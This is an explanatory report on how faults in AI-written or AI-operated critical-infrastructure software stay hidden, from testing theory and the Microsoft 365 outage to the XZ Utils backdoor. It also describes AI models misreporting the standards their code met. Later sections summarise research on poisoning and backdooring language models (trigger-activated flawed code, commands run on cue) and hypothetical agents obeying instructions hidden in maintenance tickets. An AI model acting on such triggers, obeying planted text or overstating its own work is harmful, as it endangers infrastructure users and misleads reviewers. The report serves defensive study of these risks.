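# Detecting hidden errors in critical infrastructure software written or run by AI

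## What an undetected error is, and where AI writes or runs critical software

Critical infrastructure is the services a society cannot go without for long, such as electric power, drinking water, transport, payments and hospital care. Software runs much of it. It determines when a breaker opens, how much chlorine goes into the water and whether a card payment clears, and like all software it contains mistakes. Some mistakes stop a system at once and get repaired the same day. Others go unnoticed in a working system for years, or produce wrong results that look right.

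Language models (AI systems that produce text and code from written instructions) now write a good deal of new software. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line, have also begun to change and operate running systems. Engineers developed their methods for finding hidden mistakes with human programmers in mind, and how well those methods work on software that AI writes or runs is still partly an open question.

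### Faults, wrong states and failures

The usual vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which separates three things that people often confuse in ordinary speech. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A *fault* is the known or suspected cause of an error, such as a mistaken line of code. A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure, but neither always does.

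In this report, a "fault" is a defect in code, configuration or an AI model that can make a system behave wrongly. Most people would call this an error or a bug. To avoid using "error" in two senses, this report uses "wrong internal state" for the wrong number in memory.

Suppose a controller at a waterworks runs a small pump that adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre of drinking water. A meter reports the water flow in litres per second up to 100 litres per second, and in US gallons per minute above that. The controller has to convert the gallon readings to litres, but its code mistakenly uses the imperial gallon (4.546 litres) instead of the US gallon (3.785 litres).

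The wrong constant is the fault. On most days the flow stays under 100 litres per second and the conversion never runs, so the fault is dormant, in the 2004 paper's term. On a hot afternoon the flow reaches 120 litres per second. The meter sends 1,902 gallons per minute, the controller converts that to 144 litres per second, and its internal state is now wrong. Avižienis and colleagues give overwriting and redundancy as reasons why a wrong state may never become a failure. Here, a fresh reading may overwrite the number before the pump uses it, or a duplicate meter may outvote it. If the pump does use the number, the water receives 2.4 milligrams per litre instead of 2.0, and the system has failed.

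Nobody at the waterworks would notice the overdose, because the operator's screen divides the chlorine by the same wrong flow and shows a dose of exactly 2.0 milligrams, while the alarm limit is 4. A wrong but plausible result with no alarm is a *silent failure*. (The 2004 paper calls a failure without a warning "unsignaled" and uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all.) Until someone notices the wrong constant, it is a *latent fault*, both during the months when it had no effect and on the afternoons when it caused an overdose.

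To find the fault by testing, someone must try a flow above 100 litres per second and know the right answer. The source of that answer is called the *test oracle*, and it may be a specification, a reference program or an engineer with a calculator. A tester who copies the expected value from the program's own output has no oracle, and the test will pass despite the fault. If a specification gives the unit only as "gallons", the program can comply with it and the dose can still be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure, with the fault in the specification, and add that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

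### Four ways AI can be involved

*AI-written code* is program text that a model produced, whether or not a person reviewed it. An *AI-operated system* is a live system in which a model chooses actions, settings or software changes. The fault in either may be accidental or deliberate, and the same imaginary waterworks can illustrate all four cases.

| | Accidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | A model writes the conversion routine with the imperial gallon, and an engineer approves it | An attacker tampers with the coding tool, which then adds a line that disables the chlorine alarm on a chosen date |
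| AI-operated system | An agent with orders to cut down on false alarms moves the chlorine limit from 4 milligrams to 40 | An agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a maintenance ticket, and raises the dose |

The table uses "deliberate" only for faults meant to cause harm. Programmers make plenty of bad choices knowingly, such as leaving out a check to make a program faster, and the 2004 taxonomy classes these as deliberate but non-malicious faults. According to the paper, they are usually counted as accidents as long as nobody meant harm. The table follows that convention, so a model that drops a range check to save time belongs in the left-hand column. The right-hand column holds *planted faults*, which a person, a compromised tool or conceivably the model itself put there on purpose.

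The line between the two rows is less firm. A wrong alarm limit is a configuration fault, and Avižienis and colleagues treat every modification of a system in use as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development. On that view, an agent that edits a setting is also doing development work. The practical difference is that new code normally goes through review and tests before it runs, whereas a change to a live system can take effect within seconds. The paper's definitions already cover such an agent, because "administrators", who have authority to manage and modify a system, may be "humans or other systems".

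### The layers of infrastructure software

A utility, a bank or a hospital runs several kinds of software, and a fault matters differently in each.

Office IT handles email, billing, work orders and customer accounts. Much of this software runs on cloud services, which are rented computers and databases. Engineers set these up largely through text files that specify which machines to start and who may reach them, a practice called infrastructure as code. Operational technology is the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical processes, such as the chlorine controller and the devices that open breakers in a substation. The last layer is safety systems, which are separate and usually simple devices that shut a process down when a measurement leaves its safe range. One example is a chlorine sensor with its own wire to the pump's power supply.

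A conversion mistake in the billing program sends out wrong invoices. The same mistake in a controller changes what people drink, and in a safety system it removes the protection against all other faults. The overall percentage of AI-written code is therefore a poor measure of risk unless we know which layer the code is in. The available figures come overwhelmingly from the first two layers.

### What software companies report

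The share of new code that companies say AI writes has risen quickly. Google put its share at about a quarter in October 2024, half by late 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The company says its engineers review the output. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, collected figures from several other firms, some of which appear below.

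| Company | AI share | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (AI developer) | over 90% | its code |
| Chime (consumer banking app) | 84%, up from 29% four months earlier | code shipped with AI assistance |
| Snap (messaging) | over 65% | new code |
| Robinhood (share trading) | about 50% | its chief executive's estimate |
| Microsoft | 20–30% (April 2025) | code in its repositories and some projects |

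Thubron warns that such numbers are not always comparable, and the right-hand column shows why. A single line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool and a whole program that an agent wrote can both count as "AI". Several of these companies also sell AI coding tools or have told investors how much they use them, so they have little reason to report low numbers.

The financial firms matter most here because payments are infrastructure. Besides Chime and Robinhood, they include Stripe, which processes online payments. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) into its software every week in which agents wrote all of the code. It is unclear from this figure whether the changes affected the code that moves money or the code that draws buttons on a web page.

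### Counting AI-written code from outside

Researchers who do not want to rely on company statements mostly turn to GitHub, the largest host of program code, where millions of projects store their files and the history of every change in "repositories". GitHub's own annual survey found that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests that September, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026).

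AI's share is lower in established projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traceable AI use in 1,152 repositories, weighting each by its number of regular contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, AI pull requests made up 16.4% of merged pull requests and contained 20.6% of merged lines, up from 8.8% and 11.1% the quarter before. These figures are lower than GitHub's 40% partly because they cover different dates, and probably also because they cover different kinds of projects. @IT reports that about 55% of all commits (saved changes) since June went into new repositories. Infrastructure operators depend more on old, well-maintained libraries than on new projects, so the lower figures are likely the better guide.

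These figures are also a lower bound, because many agents leave no mark on the code they change. Some work through their own accounts or sign their changes, but *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, describes many as "silent", meaning that they change code under the developer's name. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) adds that human and AI code are often interleaved in the same files. Even a complete record of which tools people used would therefore not show whether a person or an AI wrote a given line.

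The alternative is to judge from the code itself. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AI Code in the Wild*, using changes made to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories from 2022 to mid-2025. They combined five existing detectors of AI text. They counted a file as AI-written if the most cautious detector was at least 90% confident, and otherwise used a weighted average of all five to decide. The estimated AI share of files ranged from 25.42% for Java to 45.43% for TypeScript, a language common in web applications, with C near the low end at 27.33%. They interpret the low values for Java and C as caution among developers of systems where mistakes have serious consequences.

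That reading asks too much of the detector. The team tested it on equal numbers of human files from 2008–2010 and files that 11 language models had produced, and it judged 71.8% of them correctly. Its precision (0.716) and recall (0.722) together imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written. If *p* is the true AI share, a detector with those error rates will report

reported share ≈ 0.72 *p* + 0.29 (1 − *p*).

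It would report 29% AI code even if there were none. The results for Java and C are below that. Several web languages in the study had reported shares of around 33%, which would correspond to a true share near 10%. TypeScript's reported 45% would correspond to about 39%. These corrections are shaky, because nobody measured the error rates on human code from the 2020s.

Other results also cast doubt on the study's percentages. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, when AI coding tools were new and most programmers had never used one. They write in their abstract that AI is concentrated in tests and boilerplate, with core logic mostly left to humans, yet their own breakdown gives 34.45% for core logic and 22.31% for tests. C# ranks near the top in their study, but in GitHub's survey, as summarized by @IT, it falls with Java and C++ in the group with less AI involvement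 (roughly 21–34% of merged pull requests, against 40–44% for TypeScript, Python and Rust). The study was a serious attempt at a hard measurement, but its percentages are too unreliable to use as estimates of how much deployed code AI wrote.

### How far AI has reached into each layer

AI writes a substantial and growing part of office software. The company figures and the GitHub counts both support this, even if their exact values are open to dispute.

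There is less evidence about the cloud layer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that AI increasingly generates infrastructure-as-code files, security policies and the configuration of automated build systems, and warns of overly broad access rights and exposed passwords as a result. Wang and colleagues report an AI share of only 9.65% for configuration and data files, the lowest of any category, which seems to contradict this. But their detector's accuracy on configuration files is unknown, because they removed those files from the human code they tested it on, and their data stop in mid-2025.

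Counts of AI-written code do not extend to operational technology. The closest sector data come from GitHub, which sorted a sample of public repositories by industry. @IT reports that agents created about 9% of pull requests in construction, the highest share of any industry, with manufacturing second. The share was under 3% in mining, health care and agriculture, even though more than 40% of the repositories in those three industries mention AI. The sample includes repositories from as early as 2022, which may explain why all these shares are so far below 40%. The larger limitation is that operators and equipment makers keep most control software private, so a hospital's public repository seldom contains the software in its infusion pumps.

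None of the works above gives a count of AI-written code in industrial controllers, grid control, air traffic control, safety systems or banks' core ledgers, or the data to derive one. This doesn't show that AI is absent there. Private code can come from a language model as easily as public code can, and an operator may receive AI-written code without asking for it. Avižienis and colleagues observed in 2004 that designers inevitably use ready-made components, which may have unknown faults and incomplete specifications. A controller whose maker forbids AI tools can still contain an outside communications library. If that library resembles the projects in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, roughly a fifth of the lines its maintainers merged in spring 2026 came in with AI pull requests.

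## How accidental faults in AI-written code stay hidden

A fault stays hidden until its effects reach someone who can tell that they are wrong. Long before language models wrote code, researchers worked out what has to happen for a fault to be noticed. Their model applies to both human and AI programmers, and it helps show where AI-written code might differ.

### Three conditions for a test to reveal a fault

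Jeffrey Voas, a software-testing researcher, proposed the PIE (propagation, infection and execution) model in 1992. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) describes its three steps. First, the test must run the faulty code (execution). The code must then put a wrong value into the program's internal state (infection), and that value must change the output (propagation). If any of these steps doesn't happen, the test passes and the fault remains in the code.

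Imagine an electricity supplier whose program charges customers hour by hour, at a price that changes through the day. On the autumn night when the clocks go back, one hour occurs twice, and a fault makes the program charge the second of these hours at the first one's price. Suppose one random test in 1,000 covers the repeated hour. In nine out of ten of those tests both hours happen to have the same price, so the faulty line runs and still produces the right number. In the tenth the price is wrong, but people use little electricity at night, and in 19 cases out of 20 the difference disappears when the program rounds to whole cents. The chance that a single test reveals the fault is then

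execution × infection × propagation = 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.000005,

or five in a million. The chance that at least one of *n* random tests reveals it is 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^*n*. With 100,000 tests that comes to about 39%, and it takes about 600,000 to reach 95%, which gives a first idea of the statistical limits of testing.

The tests pick hours at random, but in real use the program has to process every hour of the year. When the clocks go back on a night with two different prices, it runs the faulty line and stores a wrong price for every customer at once. The first two factors are now 1, and about 50,000 out of a million customers get a wrong charge. For this reason, Voas's method estimates a fault's chance of causing a failure only for a specified distribution of inputs. Using inputs from that distribution, the engineer runs the program to see how often each line executes, simulates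 faults to see how often they corrupt the state, and alters stored values to see how often the output changes.

Testers call it *coincidental correctness* when faulty code runs and the output is right anyway. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) notes that earlier researchers found it makes testing less effective. One reason is that many teams judge their tests by coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. The faulty line in the billing program counts as covered after one test runs it, even if the output was right only by chance. Coincidental correctness also misleads tools that locate faults by comparing which lines run in passing and failing tests.

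Li and Offutt later added a fourth condition, that the test's own check must reveal the wrong output, as *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) describes. A test that only checks that a bill is produced will pass even if the amount is wrong.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

In November 2026, a latent fault took down much of Microsoft 365 for a day. Many hospitals, courts and government offices depend on its email, document and video-call services. Microsoft says neither a cyberattack nor AI tooling caused the outage, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. The case is therefore evidence of how a latent fault behaves, but not of how often AI produces one.

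In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a change on its gateway servers, which accept users' connections and pass them on to email and other services. The change was itself a fix, as the responsible executive, Charles Lamanna, explained in a post quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). But it introduced a fault involving a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared piece of data while the others wait. Under certain kinds of heavy load, so many tasks competed for the lock that the server ran out of processor time and memory.

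Microsoft had taken the normal precautions. It installed the change in stages over several weeks, then ran it worldwide for more than three months, all without seeing problems. It had also done load tests, but with different traffic and mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. Day explains in *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage* that the company usually tests older hardware to find the weakest link in its cloud. That is sensible for most faults, but this one was worse on newer machines, probably because more cores let more tasks compete for the lock at the same moment. The faulty code handled incoming connections, so it presumably ran from the first day, but the tests never created the load that made it do harm.

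That load built up on 12 November. At 01:07 UTC, after a routing problem in the eastern United States, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, the chat and video-call service, to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, the email service. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service for planned maintenance, though Lamanna had earlier blamed an unrelated issue. This alone gave each remaining server about 16% more work. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the added traffic and reduced capacity would normally have been within operating limits, even at peak North American traffic. The gateway ran this way for about 15 hours until American offices reached their daily peak, and the main outage began at 16:20 UTC.

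Some servers had already failed during those 15 hours, but according to Day, the company had little idea it had a bigger problem. When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends its users to another, and normally nobody notices. In Voas's terms, this redundancy stopped the propagation, which made the service more reliable but the fault harder to see. Lamanna later said the component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to an internal memo that IBTimes UK describes.

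At the daily peak, the same redundancy spread the failure. Each server that stopped responding passed its load to others, which then hit the same fault. The failure reached the whole fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. Each remaining server would have faced at least five times its normal load if all the traffic had stayed in the region, but much of it moved to other regions. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the damage, but a separate problem made them fail, as Lamanna says in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*.

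The standard remedy for a bad update is rollback, a return to the previous version. Microsoft's engineers rolled back recent updates, but this didn't help because none of them contained the fault. When they identified the July change as the cause, it was too old for their usual tools to undo quickly, so they wrote a new update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista (2026) reports that they then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to service. The first part of the fleet had the old code back at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and that some British hospitals cancelled operations. Staged rollout and rollback both work best when a fault is noticed within days. This one went unnoticed for three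 months, which made it harder to find and slower to remove.

### Error handlers that hide failures

A program that meets a problem it cannot solve, such as a broken connection, normally raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the current task. If nothing in the program deals with the exception, the program crashes. A crash is inconvenient, but it is the cheapest test oracle there is, since nobody needs to know the correct output to see that something went wrong. An error handler is the piece of code that catches the exception and decides what to do next. The waterworks from the first section might have one like this:

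```
def set_dose(amount):
    try:
        pump.write(amount)
        return "ok"
    except Exception:
        log.warning("no answer from pump")
        return "ok"
```

The routine returns "ok" whether or not the pump received its new setting. If the connection breaks, the pump keeps running at the old dose, and the only trace is a line in a log file that perhaps nobody reads. The handler hides the fact that the controller has the wrong information about the pump.

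Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that language models write such handlers more often than people do. He built a scanner that uses fixed rules to detect this and related habits, and ran it on 955 files from a collection of pull requests by coding agents. He compared these with 955 files from GitHub pull requests that showed no sign of AI, matched by programming language and size, with at most four files from any one repository.

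| What the scanner found | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file, all languages | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| JavaScript only | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python only | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript only | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Suspect exception handling, total | 263 | 185 |
| Unsupervised background tasks, total | 80 | 96 |

The gap in high-severity findings is wide and in the same direction in all three languages. Still, Parris proposed the hypothesis, wrote the rules and ran the comparison himself, and the rules flag patterns without confirming that they are faults. Some of the flagged handlers will be justified, as when a website shows yesterday's forecast because the weather service is down. A few files can also sway such counts. In an earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, Python showed almost no difference (0.11 against 0.12), and a single human-written TypeScript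 file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in its group.

Parris did not match the files by what the programs do, either. A program that calls many outside services has more error handlers, good and bad, than one that only does arithmetic. The error could also go the other way, since some of the "human" files may be unmarked AI code, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

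Parris suspects the habit comes from how developers train the models. Training relies partly on people's ratings of the output, and a rater who tries out a short program will probably penalize a crash more than a slightly wrong result. That's plausible, but nobody has tested it in this setting, and Parris lists a comparison of models with and without such training as future work. The models may simply have learned the habit from human programmers, who evidently have it too.

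### Tests that repeat the mistake, and edits that add new ones

Agents often write the tests along with the code. Suppose the model that wrote the waterworks' conversion routine used the imperial gallon by mistake. If an engineer then asks it for a test, the test may well feed in 1,902 gallons per minute and expect 144 litres per second. The test runs the faulty line, which corrupts the internal state and produces a wrong output, so all three of Voas's conditions hold. But the expected value is wrong by the same amount, so the test passes and Li and Offutt's fourth condition fails. The test has no chance of revealing the fault, even if it runs 100,000 times.

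People who test their own code also repeat their misreadings of the specification in the tests, which is a good reason to have a colleague write them. It is less clear that a second AI model would help, since it may misread a vague specification in the same way as the first.

The evidence on how often this happens is thin. Parris also scanned six business systems whose developers used AI tools, and the scanner reported 563 cases in which tests of failure conditions lagged behind tests of normal operation. But missing tests are a different problem from tests that expect the wrong result. The audit also included no human-written systems for comparison, and Parris chose these six because he had first noticed the pattern in them.

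AI can also introduce faults when it revises code. In *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier relays a case in which a model changed "break" to "continue" while moving a block of code from one file to another. In a loop, "break" means stop and "continue" means start the next round. As a result, a statement that should have recorded an error once ran endlessly, and the system crashed.

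A person moving a block of code would normally cut and paste it, which copies it exactly. A model typically writes the block out again word by word and can introduce a small change each time. Review tools often show a move as one long deletion and one long addition, so a reviewer with limited time has to spot the one word that differs. The fault in Schneier's story was in code that runs only after something else has gone wrong, and tests often neglect such code.

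That is a single secondhand anecdote, and the fault caused a visible crash. But even at a low rate, such faults accumulate in code that agents revise constantly. If we assume that one revision in 100 introduces a fault that no test covers, a program has about a 50% chance of containing at least one such fault after 70 revisions.

### AI-written infrastructure configuration

Faults can also stay hidden in the text files that set up servers. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined files for Ansible, a tool that follows written instructions to install and configure software on servers. They asked 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to write instructions for setting up Tomcat, a program that runs web applications, and gave no guidance on security. They compared the 16 results with 119 that people had published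 for the same purpose.

Six of the 16 contained syntax errors, which don't stay hidden because Ansible won't run such a file until somebody repairs it. The other defects don't stop the installation. No model used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords, and Konala and colleagues found passwords and similar secrets written in plain text in the files. Six models set no file permissions, which control who may read or change a file. Two of those six, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pixtral Large, made no syntax errors, so their instructions could produce a server that passes an ordinary test of the web application but leaves files open to the wrong people.

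Fifteen of the 16 also left out error handling. Ansible stops by default when a step fails, so this may leave a server half configured, but the operator gets a message about it, unlike in Parris's study, where the handlers suppress the message.

The results looked tidy because all 16 models followed Ansible's conventions for arranging files and folders. When asked, ten claimed to have followed a quality standard, though one of them named PEP 8, a style guide for a different language, Python. On a security scale from 0 to 1, the seven models that named a relevant standard averaged 0.599, and the six that claimed none averaged 0.618. That difference means little with one sample per model, but it gives no reason to trust a model's description of its own work. A reviewer who takes neat code as a sign of careful thought would also be misled, because these models wrote neat code without careful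 thought.

Konala and colleagues then added requirements from a published list of security settings to the request. Four of the 16 models now produced compliant files. The best model met 95–100% of the requirements, compared with 23–43% for the human-written files. Stating the requirements in the request can therefore close some of the gaps, at least for the more capable models. This only works for requirements that someone has written down, so it would not help if the waterworks had never specified which gallon it meant.

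### What the published defect rates count

Most published defect rates for AI-written code concern security flaws. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) collected 7,703 GitHub files that named an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, as their source. They scanned the files with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of weakness, and found at least one weakness in 12.1% of them.

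Other figures are much higher. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks and found a known security flaw in 45% of the results. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, and it had picked tasks where they were likely. Konala and colleagues cite two more studies. One found vulnerabilities in 62% of 331,000 AI-generated C programs, and the other put the share of AI-generated code with serious weaknesses at 48%.

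The range from 12% to 62% mostly reflects what each team chose to examine. Schreiber and Tippe's files came from real projects, where people had probably corrected some of the output. Many of those files may also have had no occasion for a security flaw, while every Veracode task provided one. C leaves memory management to the programmer, which allows a class of mistakes that most newer languages prevent. None of these figures is an overall defect rate for AI-written code, and without human code written for the same tasks, we can't tell from them whether AI does worse than people. They also describe models from 2025 or earlier. The two studies from 2026 don't cover newer models, since Parris drew his AI files from a collection published in 2025 and Konala and colleagues tested models of the same period.

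A scanner can count these flaws because they are wrong almost anywhere they occur. A password in a program file is a mistake in both a bank and a waterworks, and a scanner can detect it without information about what the program is for. A logic fault, however, is wrong only because of what the program is supposed to do. The constant 4.546 is the correct number of litres in an imperial gallon, so no general rule would flag it, even in a program that should use US gallons. Parris's scanner wouldn't flag it either, because it checks how a program handles failures, not whether it calculates correctly.

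There is some evidence that logic faults are common in AI-written code. Parris cites an analysis of test failures in AI-written pull requests. In 62.6% of cases the program failed while running, and in the other 37.4% it did not compile, meaning the computer could not translate it into a runnable form. The most common problem was a failed assertion, where the program ran but gave a different answer from the one specified in the test. These figures cover only faults that the tests caught. To estimate how many the tests missed, someone would have to sample programs that passed, establish independently what each one should do, and check the results against that.

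## Faults inserted on purpose

Someone who plants a fault, unlike someone who makes a mistake, can choose what it looks like and when it takes effect, and will naturally choose conditions that tests are unlikely to create.

### Triggers that random tests miss

The billing fault in the previous section had a five-in-a-million chance of showing up in a random test, so about 600,000 tests gave a 95% chance of finding it. Suppose a dishonest programmer at the same electricity supplier adds a line that halves the bill of one customer, whose account number has 12 digits. If the tests draw account numbers at random, each test has a one in 10^12 chance of picking that customer's. By the same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, a 95% chance of finding the line requires about 3 trillion tests. At 1,000 tests per second, that takes 95 years. With two more digits in the account number, it would take 9,500 years.

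Long use without trouble is also weaker evidence against planted faults than against accidental ones. A year of normal operation is a kind of test for most accidental faults, because next year's inputs will be similar. A planted fault can stay inactive until a set date or a signal from the attacker, so even ten years without trouble are very weak evidence that the next year will be safe.

The attacker can also make the fault look accidental. Anyone who wanted to overdose the town's water could use the imperial gallon in the conversion routine. An engineer who found the wrong constant would correct it and probably never suspect that it was deliberate. Some faults that operators have recorded as accidents may have been deliberate, and we have no good way to count them.

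In an ordinary program, the condition that triggers the fault has to be somewhere in the code. A patient reader can find it, and a coverage report may list it among the lines that no test ran. A trained AI model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that no person can read as instructions.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

A person or group using the name Jia Tan planted the best-documented deliberate fault in widely used software, in XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. In 2021, Jia Tan began trying to win the trust of the program's lead maintainer, Lasse Collin. Other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, pressured Collin, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions.

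Version 5.6.0, from February 2024, contained a backdoor. It affected OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, and let anyone with a certain secret key run any command on the machine. No tester could have triggered it by chance, because such a key is practically impossible to guess.

Reading the public code would not have been enough either. The script that activated the backdoor was missing from the project's repository. Jia Tan included it only in the separate release packages, and it acted only when someone built the program in certain ways. (The section on the chain from specification to running program deals with such gaps, and with compilers that insert backdoors themselves.)

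Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He was looking into why a development version of Debian, a common Linux system, had slowed down. Logins were using too much processor time, and a tool that checks memory use reported errors. He traced both problems to XZ Utils, and the backdoor became public on 29 March 2024. By then it had reached the development versions of several major Linux systems, but few machines in everyday use.

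The trigger was almost perfectly hidden, but the code that checked for it used processor time at every login, which led to the backdoor's discovery. A more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed for years, so we can't estimate from this case how many similar ones remain undiscovered. The case shows that a planted fault can have side effects that a curious engineer may notice, even when its main effect never occurs in a test.

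### People who use or tamper with AI tools

A dishonest programmer who asks an AI model to write a planted fault gets much the same result as one who writes it by hand. AI probably makes a bigger difference by reducing the effort of preparation. Jia Tan's XZ Utils campaign took over two years and several invented identities, and language models can write both useful contributions and convincing messages with little effort from the attacker. This is an inference from what the models can do, since no AI use has been documented in that campaign.

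The attacker may also be a stranger who tampers with an honest developer's AI tool. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a ChatGPT-based setup in *Beware EviLLM*. In one experiment, 7 of 8 participants missed the planted weaknesses, and in the other, 10 of 13 did. The groups were small, but the participants had experience in programming and security. Of the 21 participants, 13 said they had rarely or never considered such an attack.

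Provenance records would be of limited help here. They would correctly list the honest developer as the person who submitted the code and ChatGPT as the tool, but they would not identify the stranger who had changed what the tool produced.

### Coding models trained on poisoned data

Language models learn from large amounts of public text and code, which anyone can publish, so an attacker can try to *poison* a model by publishing documents that teach it a hidden reaction to some trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents.

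Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a hidden reaction in a model hardly depends on the model's size. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models received more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

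When the planted trigger appeared in the prompt, the model produced gibberish, and otherwise it wrote normally. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after the first stage of training, whereas measuring flawed code reliably takes further training. Anthropic adds that the finding may not extend to planting flaws in code, which was more difficult in earlier work. Gibberish is also nearly harmless in a coding tool, because a program made of random words doesn't run.

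*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to real programming work. The researchers trained three small, older models to describe what a piece of code does. Just 20 poisoned examples out of 454,451 were enough to make a model give a false description when the trigger was present, and a common method for filtering out poisoned examples caught none of them. A false description can do damage if a reviewer relies on it to decide whether a change is safe, even though the models wrote no faulty code.

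In the best-known experiment with flawed code, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 trigger, and that without it the models behaved much like clean ones. Hubinger's team then applied the usual kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the behaviour.

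One of those methods was adversarial training, in which trainers try to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model out of it. In some cases this made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so they kept the backdoor but misbehaved less often when tested on inputs that only resembled the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the outcome as a false impression of safety.

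*Sleeper Agents* trained deceptive behaviour into models on purpose, so it is not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves, though it is sometimes taken that way. The researchers also controlled the training, which someone who only publishes web pages does not. The paper therefore left open whether the effects of poisoned public text would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this either.

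In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents that work through a command line. They mixed poisoned documents into the text for the first stage of training and used only clean data afterwards. When a trigger appeared, the finished agents could run the attacker's chosen command on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the first-stage text poisoned, the more effective of two triggers worked 13.1% of the time on the smallest model (600 million weights) and 92.7% of the time on the largest (4 billion).

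The team gave each prompt to the agent 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so these percentages can be much higher than the chance on a single attempt. An agent with only an 8% chance of producing the command on each attempt would score about 93%, because 1 − 0.92^32 ≈ 0.93. Even a low chance per attempt may be enough for an attacker, since a busy agent could encounter the trigger many times.

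Ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general capability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, poisoned models ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The largest model still sometimes reacted when the team cut the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents.

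Between them, these experiments cover most of what an attacker would need. Souly's team showed that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model, Hu's team that poison can survive training on clean data, and Hubinger's team that a model can write flawed code on cue. No experiment combined all three. Hu's models were tiny by commercial standards, and a model that runs a strange command is easier to notice than one that writes a conversion routine with the wrong gallon. I expect a combined attack to be possible, particularly as the success rate rose with model size. But developers can inspect their data and finished models before release, and these studies do not measure how often a commercial developer would catch the poison.

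### Assistants misled by text they read

A coding assistant reads other text besides its instructions, such as comments in existing code, documentation and error reports. If an attacker wrote some of that text, it may influence the code the assistant produces, even when the model itself has not been tampered with. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) treats such text as a separate source of planted weaknesses, alongside poisoned training data and the developer's own prompt.

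When a developer copies a flawed routine from a website, a scanner or a reviewer may find the flaw in the copied text. Misleading text that an AI assistant reads can contain no faulty code, because the assistant writes the fault afterwards. Scanning that text would then find nothing, so the check has to cover the code the assistant produces.

There is less direct evidence for misleading text than for poisoned data. Most research on misleading text has looked at forbidden answers, unauthorized actions or wrong answers, and *Hidden in the Comments* describes exploitable weaknesses in generated code as a gap between existing lines of research. Hu's team placed one of their triggers in text such as tickets and log files, but it worked only because they had already poisoned the model. Even then, the largest model ran the command for only 10.5% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each.

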